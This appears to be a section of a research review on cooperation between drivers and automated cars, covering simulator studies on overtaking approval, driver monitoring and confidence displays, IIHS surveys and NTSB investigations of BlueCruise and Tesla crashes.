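Drivers who steer by hand often move towards the centre line before overtaking. *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022) gave drivers of an automated car the same option through a "Sneak Peek" function. While deciding whether to overtake, they could shift the car within its lane using either the steering wheel or a touchscreen slider.

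In the example above, moving 30 centimetres to the left increases the visible distance from 124 to 280 metres, because the line of sight passes the vehicle in front at a much shallower angle. Staying farther back also helps. If the driver's eyes are 45 metres behind the vehicle instead of 20, the visible distance is 279 metres without any shift.

Twenty-seven people, with an average age of 25, each came up behind a slow van 18 times in a simulator. The car proposed overtaking when it was 45 metres behind the van. Participants used the function in 83 per cent of the trials. They used it in more than 90 per cent when the van was in the middle or on the left of its lane, but in only 64 per cent when it was on the right and blocked less of the view. This suggests that they were moving the car to see better and not just trying out a new feature.

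They also decided faster with the steering wheel than with the touchscreen (6.9 seconds on average, compared with 14.3) and spent a larger share of the decision time looking at the road ahead (97 per cent, compared with 77). The steering wheel therefore seems the better control for shifting the car, since an interface meant to help drivers check the road should not make them look away from it. Many participants still preferred a button for the final approval, partly because the steering-wheel version used the indicator, which already has another meaning.

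Participants accepted 97.7 per cent of the proposals. In five of the 486 trials, they approved when it wasn't safe, and the oncoming vehicle had to brake or the two vehicles collided. This result is far better than in the 2019 experiment, but Pichen and colleagues describe no non-driving task, so their drivers had probably been watching the road. Oncoming traffic was also light, so many of the approvals would have been safe even if the driver hadn't looked. The experiment shows that people use the function, but it had no comparison group that couldn't shift the car, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the function prevents.

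### Pointing out a vehicle that may cut in

A person can sometimes predict other vehicles' movements better than an automated car can. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) describes a lorry on a merging lane that is about to end. A human driver realises that the lorry will have to move over. The researchers' software, adapted from a system already demonstrated on public motorways, recognises cut-ins mainly from vehicles' speeds and positions, and it predicts that the lorry will go straight on.

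The driver can correct this prediction by looking at the lorry and pressing a button. An eye tracker measures the direction of the driver's gaze, and the software selects the vehicle closest to that direction. It compares angles rather than distances because a small error in measuring gaze becomes a large sideways error far down the road. The software then sets the lorry's probability of changing lanes to 1 and plans as usual.

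A simplified calculation shows why this changes what the car does. Suppose the car can keep its speed or slow down gently. Keeping its speed has a cost of 1 if the lorry stays in its lane and 10 if it cuts in, because the car would then have to brake hard. Slowing down has a cost of 3 either way. If the probability of a cut-in is p, the expected cost of keeping speed is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

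If the software's own estimate of p is 0.1, this comes to 1.9, so the car keeps its speed. Once the driver has marked the lorry, it comes to 10, and the car slows down. In this example, the car slows whenever p is above about 0.22.

Wang and colleagues argue that the driver's input can't compromise safety because the car still chooses the manoeuvre. This is slightly overstated, since a false prediction could make the car brake or change lanes for no reason. But the driver can only warn of a possible danger and can't declare the road clear. A mistake therefore usually makes the trip a little slower or less comfortable, and if the driver isn't watching, the car just gets no extra input.

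The 2021 paper reports only the researchers' own test drives. In one, they marked a van on an entrance ramp, and the car slowed smoothly to let it in. Without their input, the car braked hard when the van entered.

*Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) then tested the design with 15 people, who used the real driving software in a simulator. Participants drove for about 12 minutes each without the function, with it, and without it again. They confirmed their choice of vehicle by tapping the steering wheel twice. The researchers chose situations that the software had difficulty predicting, such as merging lanes, tailgating traffic and a drunk driver.

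With the function, the car came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead 4.8 times on average, down from 7.0, and the total time spent that close fell by a fifth. Ratings of trust and user experience didn't change significantly. Participants made about ten inputs each, but only half changed what the car did. Eleven of the 15 said the car's behaviour after an input was sometimes unclear, and nine were annoyed or confused when nothing noticeable happened.

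These results show that human predictions can improve the driving of a real system, at least in situations chosen because the system predicts them badly. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often drivers marked a vehicle that was not going to cut in. The design also requires a driver who is already on the loop, because a driver who is reading cannot predict what a lorry will do. It might help keep drivers on the loop by giving them something to do, but the experiment didn't test that. One participant objected that a car no longer feels automated if the driver keeps pointing things out to it.

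Drivers can also help the car by identifying objects it fails to recognise. Wang and colleagues describe a simulator study by Colley and others in which drivers usually named such objects correctly, but had little time to do so at higher speeds. As with takeover requests, the car can ask for help only if it detects the problem.

### How much drivers want to do

Some drivers may want a say in the car's decisions even when it could manage alone. *The Joy of Collaborating with Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wiegand, Holländer and colleagues, 2020) studied two situations in which automation can be slow. In one, a pedestrian stood at a crossing without wanting to cross, and the car waited for 30 seconds. In the other, the car had to turn left across a stream of oncoming vehicles.

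According to a manuscript of the study, *Strong Together* (2020), 24 people tried four ways of dealing with these situations in a simulator: leaving everything to the car, taking over with a lever, pressing "Go" or "Stop", and using a more detailed dialogue in which the car explained the problem and asked for help.

| | Time for the whole drive | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" and "Stop" buttons | 139 s | 2.04 |
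| Taking over | 140 s | 2.08 |
| Detailed dialogue | 152 s | 2.25 |
| Car alone | 185 s | 3.13 |

The buttons saved 46 seconds compared with leaving everything to the car, but hardly any time compared with taking over. Participants also felt more autonomous when they took over than with either form of cooperation. But these takeovers were voluntary, and the manuscript doesn't mention participants doing anything else while the car drove. Taking over is probably much less pleasant for someone who has been reading and gets only a few seconds' notice.

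In the left turn, the display coloured the gaps between oncoming vehicles green, orange or red, and the car would not turn through a red one. This protected drivers from a bad choice, but it also means the car could already identify the safe gaps. The driver added only a preference for turning sooner. At the crossing, the driver's input was more useful, because a person can often tell from posture or a gesture that a pedestrian doesn't want to cross.

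Brand, Baumann and Schmitz (2024), in *Bridging system limits with human–machine-cooperation*, asked how much of the driving people are willing to do in such cases. Thirty-six people, with an average age of 45, played games on a tablet while a simulated Level 4 car drove through a city. It stopped five times because it couldn't interpret someone's behaviour. For example, a pedestrian waved it on, a cyclist paused at a junction to look at her phone, and a bus driver signalled that it should go first. Participants drove the route four times, each time with a different way of continuing:

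| What the driver did | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed a button once | 11 | 10 |
| Held a button down while the car moved, and released it to stop | 10 | 4 |
| Controlled the speed with a lever while the car steered | 7 | 9 |
| Drove manually | 8 | 13 |

Participants found pressing a button once or holding it down more comfortable and less mentally demanding than driving manually. Holding the button was the best compromise, with 27 of the 36 participants ranking it first or second. Some said it kept their attention on the traffic. The most common complaint about the single press was a lack of control. When participants thought a situation was unsafe, they tended to want more involvement and often chose manual driving.

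The car was stationary when it asked for a decision, so drivers had time to put down the tablet and look around. This avoids the time pressure that is the worst feature of a takeover at speed. But Brand and colleagues had designed every situation to be safe, and no sudden hazards arose, so the experiment can't show whether people who press a button check the road as carefully as those who drive themselves.

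### Whether drivers just say yes

If the car asks a driver who has been reading whether to overtake, the easiest response is to say "yes" without looking. Walch and Weber recognise this problem and say that a car should ask only when it can confirm that the driver is able to help.

The experiments differ in how much they reveal about it:

| Experiment | Non-driving task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
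| Passing a broken-down car (2016) | Film trailers | 19 of 128 unlawful proposals accepted |
| Overtaking with a blocked view (2019) | Memory task | 24 of 32 drivers approved too early |
| Overtaking after shifting sideways (2022) | None mentioned | 5 in 486 trials |
| Crossing and left turn (2020) | None mentioned | Not reported |
| Marking vehicles on a motorway (2022) | None mentioned | Not measured |
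| Standstills in a city (2024) | Tablet games | None possible, because every situation was safe |

Only the first three experiments measured wrong approvals or choices. The 2020 study measured times and opinions, the motorway study measured how the car drove and what people thought of it, and the 2024 study collected only opinions. Opinions are a poor substitute for measuring errors, because about two thirds of the participants in the 2019 experiment preferred cooperation to overtaking manually, even after the trial in which most participants had approved too early. One participant said that the car's correction of their mistake had greatly increased their trust in it.

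If an oncoming vehicle were too close in 20 of every 100 cases when the car asked for approval, a driver who always said yes would start 20 dangerous manoeuvres. At the error rate in the 2019 experiment (75 per cent), drivers would start 15, and at the 2016 rate (15 per cent), they would start 3. The two experiments asked for very different judgements, and a road sign is much easier to see than a vehicle hidden behind another. A driver's approval may therefore be quite informative when the relevant fact is in plain view, but nearly worthless otherwise.

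The car can catch some mistakes by aborting, as it did for 20 of the 32 drivers. But drivers may then leave the checking to the car. Walch and colleagues suspect that some participants kept approving until the car accepted, because they knew it would prevent a collision. One participant admitted pressing the button too thoughtlessly. This is a form of complacency, even though the design was supposed to involve the driver.

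A wrong approval can also create a new danger. An obstacle that triggers a takeover request is there whatever the driver does, but a car behind a slow vehicle is already safe and stays there if the driver doesn't answer. Following at 70 instead of 100 kilometres per hour adds about 2.6 minutes over 10 kilometres. Saving that time hardly justifies relying on a driver who has just looked up, unless the car can reliably abort.

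Walch and colleagues suggest using an eye tracker to check whether the driver has looked at the traffic, and rejecting the approval if not. This would have caught many drivers who ignored the rear-view mirror. It would have helped less with the oncoming vehicle, because most participants were already looking ahead. The car could also ask earlier, leave a larger gap or move sideways first, so that the driver can get useful information by looking.

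It seems best to ask drivers for preferences, for judgements about things they can see clearly, or for warnings that can only make the car more cautious. It is much harder to justify asking them to confirm that a road is safe when they can barely see it.

### What researchers have yet to try

Peintner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on cooperation between driver and car, selected from 776 search results. They sort the designs by use case (who is involved, in what task and why), by how driver and car divide and coordinate the work, and by interface. They think researchers have concentrated on particular scenarios and ways of interacting, and have paid too little attention to why anyone would want to cooperate. They also say it is unclear how these designs would work in real driving.

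That criticism applies to the experiments described here. They compare clicking with holding, speech with touch, and a slider with a steering wheel, but they cover few use cases. All took place in simulators, and most used young participants. They tested one driver at a time, so they don't show what happens when passengers are talking or urging the driver to hurry.

The same review overstates how consistently cooperative designs score higher than takeovers for enjoyment, ease of use and trust. Participants in the 2020 study ranked taking over almost exactly level with the two buttons.

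Repetition may matter most for uninformed approval. Some production cars already ask drivers to confirm lane changes. A commuter who answered five requests a day would answer 1,100 in a year of 220 working days, while participants in these experiments answered about 20 at most.

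## How driver and car keep each other informed

Drivers can answer the car's questions faster if they already know what it has detected, and the car can time its questions better if it can detect when the driver is reading. Many designers therefore want driver and car to exchange information throughout the drive, starting well before the car makes any request.

### What the car can show

At the very least, drivers need to know whether the automation is on and working. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, looked at the dashboards of several Level 2 cars and found that they didn't make this clear. In a Volvo and a Mercedes, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the system was on but not working properly. If no sound accompanied the change, drivers would notice it only by chance or by checking the dashboard when they should be watching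 the road.

A Tesla Model S showed much more on its screen, including the surrounding vehicles, their positions in the lanes and the lane markings. Seeing every nearby car on the screen gives a driver good reason to feel reassured. But a Level 2 driver has to catch what the car misses, and the screen shows only what the car has detected. To realise that the automation has overlooked a stopped lorry, the driver must see the lorry on the road, look down, search the screen for it and work out what its absence means. Carsten and Martens concluded that the display was better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene, and that it would be more suitable for Level 3 or 4.

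They reached this conclusion by analysing the design, without an experiment, but it is persuasive. Even a complete picture can mislead drivers, because a car may detect a stationary vehicle, show it on the screen and still not brake for it. The drivers who crashed on the test track needed to know what the car was going to do, and seeing the obstacle on a screen might have made them feel even safer.

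Displays of the car's intentions address this more directly. In the simulator experiments in Kim's *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (2024), drivers trusted and accepted the automation more when they received information about it during the drive, and announcing manoeuvres by sound worked particularly well. But in Kim's study on real roads, drivers confused the modes of a car with several levels of automation. People in an online survey also disagreed about which tasks the car would still be doing after the driver intervened. These studies used different interfaces, so they don't show that the same information raised trust and left understanding unchanged. They are still a good reason not to treat higher trust as evidence that drivers understand the car.

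### Trust that matches what the car can do

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the car can do, so calibrated trust need not be high. Carsten and Martens point out that someone who has little trust in an unreliable system is perfectly calibrated. They add that one could even see too little trust as good for safety, since a distrustful driver stays alert.

Trust can also be right on average and wrong when it matters. Suppose a car responds correctly to 99 per cent of slowing vehicles but only 60 per cent of stationary ones, and that one encounter in fifty involves a stationary vehicle. Its overall success rate is

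0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 0.98

A driver who expects the car to succeed 98 per cent of the time is right on average, but that figure is far too high when there is a stopped lorry ahead.

Experience corrects drivers' stated trust in the car faster than it corrects their behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) first led some of their 42 participants to trust the system too much and others too little. They then showed them 30 videos of takeover situations in which the system was right 95, 80 or 70 per cent of the time. Both groups quickly adjusted their stated trust to the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on which group they had started in.

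In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers' trust in a simulated Level 3 car dropped immediately after the automation failed, then recovered fully. Drivers were not simply complacent, since they trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over more often when the risk was high. But if trust recovers that quickly after a failure, the car has to keep drivers informed about its limits.

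### Showing how sure the car is

A confidence display shows the driver how well the automation is handling current conditions. In heavy snow, for example, it might indicate that the car can barely detect the lane markings, so the driver could put down a book before the car requests help.

Helldin and colleagues tested a display of seven bars in the instrument cluster, each standing for one level of confidence. Drivers with the display took over faster than those without it and spent more time on non-driving tasks, probably because they could relax while the bars were high and pay attention when the bars fell. This is encouraging because most ways of preparing drivers for a takeover reduce their free time.

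However, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback*, object that displays like these bars work only if drivers regularly glance at the instrument cluster. In a later thesis, Kunze tested a dashboard display that expressed uncertainty in a human-like form. It improved drivers' situation awareness and the calibration of their trust, and they took over more safely. It also increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks, which conflicts with Helldin's result. The results may differ because a row of bars is easier to read than Kunze's display.

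Other displays show how certain the car is about particular objects. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, with graphics that showed how certain the car was about the pedestrians and vehicles it had detected and about what the pedestrians would do next. This shows a driver where to look, which a single number for the whole car can't do. But the study measured how safe and trustworthy the car seemed, and it couldn't test whether the graphics help drivers take over because participants only watched videos.

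Like takeover requests, confidence displays work only if the car can detect its own limits. A car can easily report snow on the lane markings. But if it mistakes a stationary lorry for part of the background, its confidence may be high, and the display would then encourage the driver to keep reading instead of watching the road.

### Cues the driver can feel

Vibrations can reach a driver whose eyes and ears are busy. Telpaz and colleagues built a seat that vibrated during automated driving to show where vehicles were approaching from behind. When drivers then had to take over and change lanes immediately, they reacted faster and more efficiently with the seat than without it, and checked their mirrors more systematically.

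In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University, Pandey (2021) used vibrations to describe the road ahead. Students sat in a simulated Level 4 car and played the phone game Fruit Ninja. Half of them wore an armband with two vibrating motors and had learned five patterns, which stood for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. A pattern came 25 seconds before each event. The simulation paused at intervals, and the students answered questions about the situation either during these pauses or after the drive.

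| Average per student (134 students) | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Events identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks at the road in 16 minutes of driving | 36 | 134 |

Scores in the game hardly differed, and students did not find the cues disruptive. Pandey concluded that haptic cues can maintain situation awareness without interrupting another task.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because when students had cues, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the event, and they could name the event only by remembering what the pattern meant. On the questions about perception, comprehension and projection, the cues helped significantly in only 5 of 15 comparisons, one of which concerned projection. Some comparisons rested on very few answers, so the cues may have had benefits that the experiment could not detect.

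Students with cues also looked up less often, about once every 26 seconds rather than every 7. This is harmless in a Level 4 car, but in a Level 3 car, a driver who relied on the armband might know about an accident ahead and not know what was in the next lane. Nobody in the experiment had to take over, so we can't tell from it whether the cues would help more than the missing glances would hurt. Combining the cues with Telpaz's seat seems worth trying, provided drivers can tell the signals apart, but some students confused the signals for roadworks and an animal even with only five patterns.

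### What the car can find out about the driver

Driver monitoring means using sensors to estimate what the driver is doing and how ready they are to drive. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes approaches that fall into four groups. The last column gives the main gap in each.

| Sensor | What it records | What it might reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
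| Camera | Direction of eyes and head, facial expression | Eyes off the road, drowsiness | Whether the driver has understood what they saw |
| Wristband or electrodes | Heartbeat, sweating, breathing | Stress, effort, fatigue | What caused the change |
| Sensors on the head | Electrical activity or oxygen in the brain | Mental workload | Whether the driver is thinking about the road |
| Steering wheel and pedals | The driver's inputs | How well the driver controls the car | Anything before the driver takes over |

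Gaze is good evidence that a driver is not ready, since someone who hasn't looked up can't know much about the traffic, but it is much weaker evidence that a driver is ready. A camera would have rated many of the drivers who crashed on the test track as attentive, and would also have overrated those in the study of left turns.

Body signals might fill this gap, but they are hard to interpret. One common measure of heart-rate variability takes the differences between successive heartbeat intervals, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. For intervals of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −60, so the result is

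√((50² + 60²) ÷ 2) ≈ 55 milliseconds

Mental stress tends to lower this number. So can many other things, and a single missed beat raises it enormously.

Azimi and colleagues tested several such signals together. In a simulator, 38 people took over from the automation when a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, or when a crashed car blocked a lane. Before each takeover request, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task.

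The type of hazard affected how long drivers needed far more than the task did. Without a task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to deal with the pedestrian and under 9 seconds to deal with the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly. But timing started only at the first input, so the experiment doesn't show that busy drivers respond to a request as quickly as others. The analysis of brain activity also labels the pedestrian as the first event and the crash the second, so practice may explain some of the difference between the hazards.

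In the pedestrian trials, the sensors recorded about 4.9 brief rises in skin conductance without a task, 3.0 with a conversation and 2.0 with the memory task, although one would expect a memory task to make people sweat more. Drivers also rated the trials with the memory task as less mentally demanding. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare danger may itself be a strain, or that drivers neglected the tasks to watch the road.

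The skin measurements may simply reflect longer stretches without a task, since the number of rises per minute did not differ significantly between tasks. The heart measurements also look doubtful. Variability averaged about 195 milliseconds, several times the usual value for healthy adults, and the researchers' filter would have let through many missed beats.

Azimi and colleagues want cars to combine more kinds of sensor. Their results could equally support a simpler system, because a signal that could be caused by effort, boredom or a loose wristband adds little to a camera's data. They argue more convincingly that the car should assess the hazard as well as the driver, since a driver who is ready for a stationary wreck may not be ready for a pedestrian whose movements are hard to predict.

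A car could also use monitoring to detect misplaced trust. If the car's confidence falls and the driver keeps reading, the driver has either missed the display or trusts the car too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that most research has tried to keep trust calibrated by showing information continuously, and that very few studies have tried to detect when calibration has failed.

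### Adapting the request to the driver

If a car can estimate how long its driver will need, it can ask earlier when the driver is slow. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* proposes a rule based on the Delft simulator experiment with 57 drivers. The car predicts the takeover time and adds a buffer for the manoeuvre, which is 6.35 seconds if the predicted time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The buffers come from drivers' answers when the researchers asked how much more or less time they would have liked. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the same preferences:

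preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

| Predicted takeover time | Budget under the rule | Budget from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 8.72 s |
| 3.1 s | 8.40 s | 8.81 s |
| 5.0 s | 10.30 s | 10.44 s |

The rule has an awkward jump at 3 seconds, where a slightly slower driver gets almost a second less. The line avoids the jump and seems the better choice.

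The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed budget of 7 seconds, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. But most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have done as well. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the improvement came from adapting the budget to each driver.

The finding that performance levels off at buffers of 5 to 6 seconds has a similar problem. Every driver had 7 seconds in total, so the drivers with long buffers were the ones who took over quickly. Quick drivers may be better drivers, and giving a slow driver a longer buffer might not have the same effect. No participant experienced an adaptive budget, which the researchers intend mainly for non-urgent situations.

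*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a takeover request could adapt to. In one simulator experiment, 37 drivers had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In another, 29 drivers worked on a tablet until a warning appeared either on the windscreen or on a second tablet beside the steering wheel. The researchers divided these 29 into two groups by where they had looked. The group that looked at the road longer missed 4 warnings. The other group missed 14, 12 of them on the tablet beside the wheel.

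A car that monitors gaze could show warnings on the windscreen to drivers who rarely look up. However, the groups overlapped a great deal, scoring only 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly they separated.

Gomaa and colleagues recommend longer budgets and windscreen warnings for harmless events in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and lower displays for hazardous events in simple surroundings. The second half of this advice is hard to accept because drivers missed so many warnings on the lower display. "Complex" also had different meanings in the two experiments. In one it meant the countryside, where the car drove faster, and in the other it meant the city, where there was more traffic. A car that adapted its requests to complexity would need a single definition, and again nobody has tested an adaptive version with drivers.

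### What the exchange costs

Information meant to prepare the driver can also distract them, and a detailed picture takes longer to read than a symbol. To reduce this distraction, designers propose putting the display on the windscreen or using sound and vibration. These help with simple messages, such as a warning that a vehicle is approaching from behind, but are less suitable for explaining what the car has failed to detect.

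Keeping drivers informed also takes up some of the time that automation would free. Someone who has to check a confidence display every minute is supervising the car again, whatever its level of automation. In the experiments with Helldin's bars and Pandey's armband, people still got on with their other tasks, which suggests that this loss is avoidable. But the students with armbands did so partly by looking at the road less. For Level 3, the best compromise may be a car that gives no signal while its confidence is high and a gentle one when its confidence starts to fall.

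Surveillance is harder to prevent through design. A camera that detects drowsiness can also record who is driving, who is with them and what they do, and insurers, employers or the police may want the recordings. Physiological sensors are more intrusive. Azimi and colleagues had participants in their full study wear a wristband for a week before the drive, and asked them daily about their sleep, stress and mood. A driver who needs the car to get to work has less choice about such monitoring than a volunteer in an experiment.

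One technical answer is to store less data. Gomaa and colleagues promised participants that they would delete the video after extracting gaze direction, and a car could do the same within seconds, without sending anything to the manufacturer. Deleting the video removes the most revealing material, but a record of where a driver looked before a crash could still be used against them. Drivers also can't easily check what a car stores, or whether a software update has changed it. The body signals have added little so far, so collecting more than gaze and signs of drowsiness is hard to justify.

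## Evidence from production cars, crashes and regulation

Some cars already monitor the driver's eyes, let the driver steer along with the automation, or ask for approval before changing lanes. Records from these cars show what happens over years of ordinary use, which simulator studies cannot. They are harder to interpret than experiments, though, because owners choose their cars and crash investigators examine only drives that ended in a crash.

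### What drivers can buy

Almost all automation in private cars is Level 2, so drivers must watch the road even where they may let go of the wheel. Level 3 cars have been rare. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. Both companies' Level 3 features work only on motorways and below a set speed.

Level 2 systems differ in whether the driver must hold the wheel and in what happens when the driver steers. The table shows how four of them worked when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared them in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

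| System | Hands | If the driver steers within the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Free on mapped motorways | Lane-centring stays on |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | On the wheel (a newer version allows hands-free driving) | Lane-centring stays on |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Free under certain conditions | Lane-centring stops, and can resume once the driver has centred the car and stopped steering |
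| Tesla Autopilot | On the wheel | Lane-centring stops until the driver reactivates it |

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must stay attentive.

Cars also differ in how the driver approves a lane change. Later versions of BlueCruise change lanes when the driver taps the indicator. In some BMWs, the car proposes a lane change and the driver confirms it by glancing at the door mirror. The glance seems better, because a driver can tap a stalk while looking at a screen. But the study of left turns suggests that a glance doesn't prove the driver noticed a motorcycle in the mirror.

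### Steering along with the car

IIHS calls a system cooperative if its lane-centring stays on while the driver steers. This is a much looser requirement than haptic shared control, because a system can meet it even if the driver steers for two seconds and then does nothing for twenty minutes.

In an online survey, 1,260 regular users of the four systems watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. One showed a clear road, another showed the car passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in a third the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 40 per cent less likely than owners of the other systems to say they would stay hands-free when passing the steady trailer, and 48 per cent less likely with the weaving one. On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about staying hands-free, but owners of cooperative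 systems were 36 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that the difference arises because drivers hesitate to intervene if they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards. Whether a system required hands on the wheel probably doesn't explain the difference, because each group included one system that did and one that was hands-free. Owners' beliefs don't explain it either, because most people in both groups thought their lane-centring stayed on when they steered.

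That is plausible, but each group contained only two brands, and people who buy a Tesla may differ from people who buy a Nissan in many other ways. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, which may not match what they actually do. On the test track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle even though they had agreed to supervise the car.

Two other IIHS studies observed people's driving. In one, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Volvo S90 became disengaged when the car both steered and controlled its speed. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were less likely to become disengaged than when driving manually. This fits the earlier simulator evidence that automated steering frees drivers more than automated speed control does, and it supports leaving some of the steering to the driver.

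The other study followed three groups of drivers whose cars had different versions of a hands-on system. The third group's version had updated attention reminders. Drivers in every group took up distracting activities such as eating, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Requiring a hand on the wheel therefore doesn't keep drivers from doing other things.

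### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Partial automation might still be worth having if it prevented more crashes than it caused. At first, Nissan's system seems to do this. IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than vehicles without any crash avoidance systems, and that with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention they had 44 per cent fewer lane departure crashes.

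However, the reductions were the same on slow roads as on fast ones. Drivers mostly use partial automation on fast roads, and below 60 kilometres per hour ProPILOT Assist centres the car only when it is following another vehicle. If the automation had prevented the crashes, the reductions should have been larger on fast roads. IIHS concluded that something else about the cars or their drivers was responsible, perhaps better headlights. The comparison vehicles also lacked automatic emergency braking, which acts whether or not partial automation is on.

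This undermines the argument that society should accept out-of-the-loop drivers because automation has already made them safer. It doesn't show that partial automation causes crashes. A real benefit in routine driving could cancel out the harm from inattentive drivers, leaving the totals much the same.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Within ten days in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on US motorways at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't impose rules, describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

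| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h (roadworks) |
| Likely distraction | Navigation screen | Mobile phone |
| Ford driver impaired? | No such finding | Yes, by alcohol and possibly cannabis |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |

In both cases, the vehicle ahead had swerved out of the lane moments before, as in the test-track experiment. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars then braked or steered.

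#### Where the driver was looking

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. In between, he glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, the last just before the impact. The monitoring system still classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

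The software counted drivers as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than 5 seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the screen for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert. The driver would see the road 4 per cent of the time and, at 120 kilometres per hour, would travel 160 metres during each look away.

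Earlier in the trip, the car had twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds. So a driver who responds quickly to alerts may seem engaged without watching the road.

In Philadelphia, the camera estimated the direction of the driver's gaze but couldn't distinguish the road from an object in front of it, so a driver could read a phone held in line with the road without getting an alert.

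#### What the car could not do

Above 105 kilometres per hour, the Mach-E's cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles, and braking for them could cause a rear-end crash. The owner's manual contains warnings about other limits of the system, but not this one. The driver could hardly have learned it from experience either, since the car would have slowed for moving vehicles every day.

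Emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in San Antonio but detected no hazard. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to detect a hazard with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. Nothing therefore triggered a takeover request, so a better chime or a longer time budget would have made no difference.

BlueCruise is also one of the two systems that IIHS calls cooperative, so both drivers could have steered around the stationary vehicles without switching lane-centring off. Keeping lane-centring on while the driver steers may make people more willing to intervene, but it can't help a driver who hasn't seen the hazard.

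#### What the board recommended

The NTSB attributed both crashes to drivers who relied too much on the automation and failed to respond. Among the contributing causes, it also listed the limits of Ford's collision avoidance in San Antonio and Ford's poor control of speed in Philadelphia. Drivers could set BlueCruise up to 32 kilometres per hour above the speed limit. A car needs about 2.6 times the distance to brake to a stop from 117 kilometres per hour as it does from 72.

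The board asked Ford to:

- detect short distractions that add up over a longer period
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on
- restrict how far the car may exceed the speed limit.

It asked US regulators to require better driver monitoring and to make carmakers record what the automation was doing before a crash. It also wants federal guidelines that promote "driver engagement by design", which would allow shared steering but not require it. According to KVIA, a Texas television station, Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

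Counting accumulated glances would probably have produced an alert in San Antonio, but the alert would have had to come early. A driver who needs 2 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 7 m/s² takes about 146 metres to stop from 120 km/h, so the alert must come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle. Monitoring can warn a distracted driver even when the car hasn't detected the hazard.

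Two crashes can't show how often drivers behave like this. Better figures are hard to get, because US law doesn't require cars to record data about partial automation. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum.

### When the driver overrules the car

Neither driver intervened in the two BlueCruise crashes. The NTSB has also investigated a crash in which the driver's intervention was the problem. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. In 2026, the board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

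Designers normally let the driver override the automation because the automation may be wrong. A driver who accelerates hard may be getting out of the way of a lorry. But the same rule also lets the car accelerate when a driver presses the wrong pedal. Some carmakers already cut the power when a driver presses the accelerator hard with an obstacle right in front of the car. This is easiest to justify at low speed, where a false detection does little harm. On a motorway, cutting the power wrongly could cause a collision.

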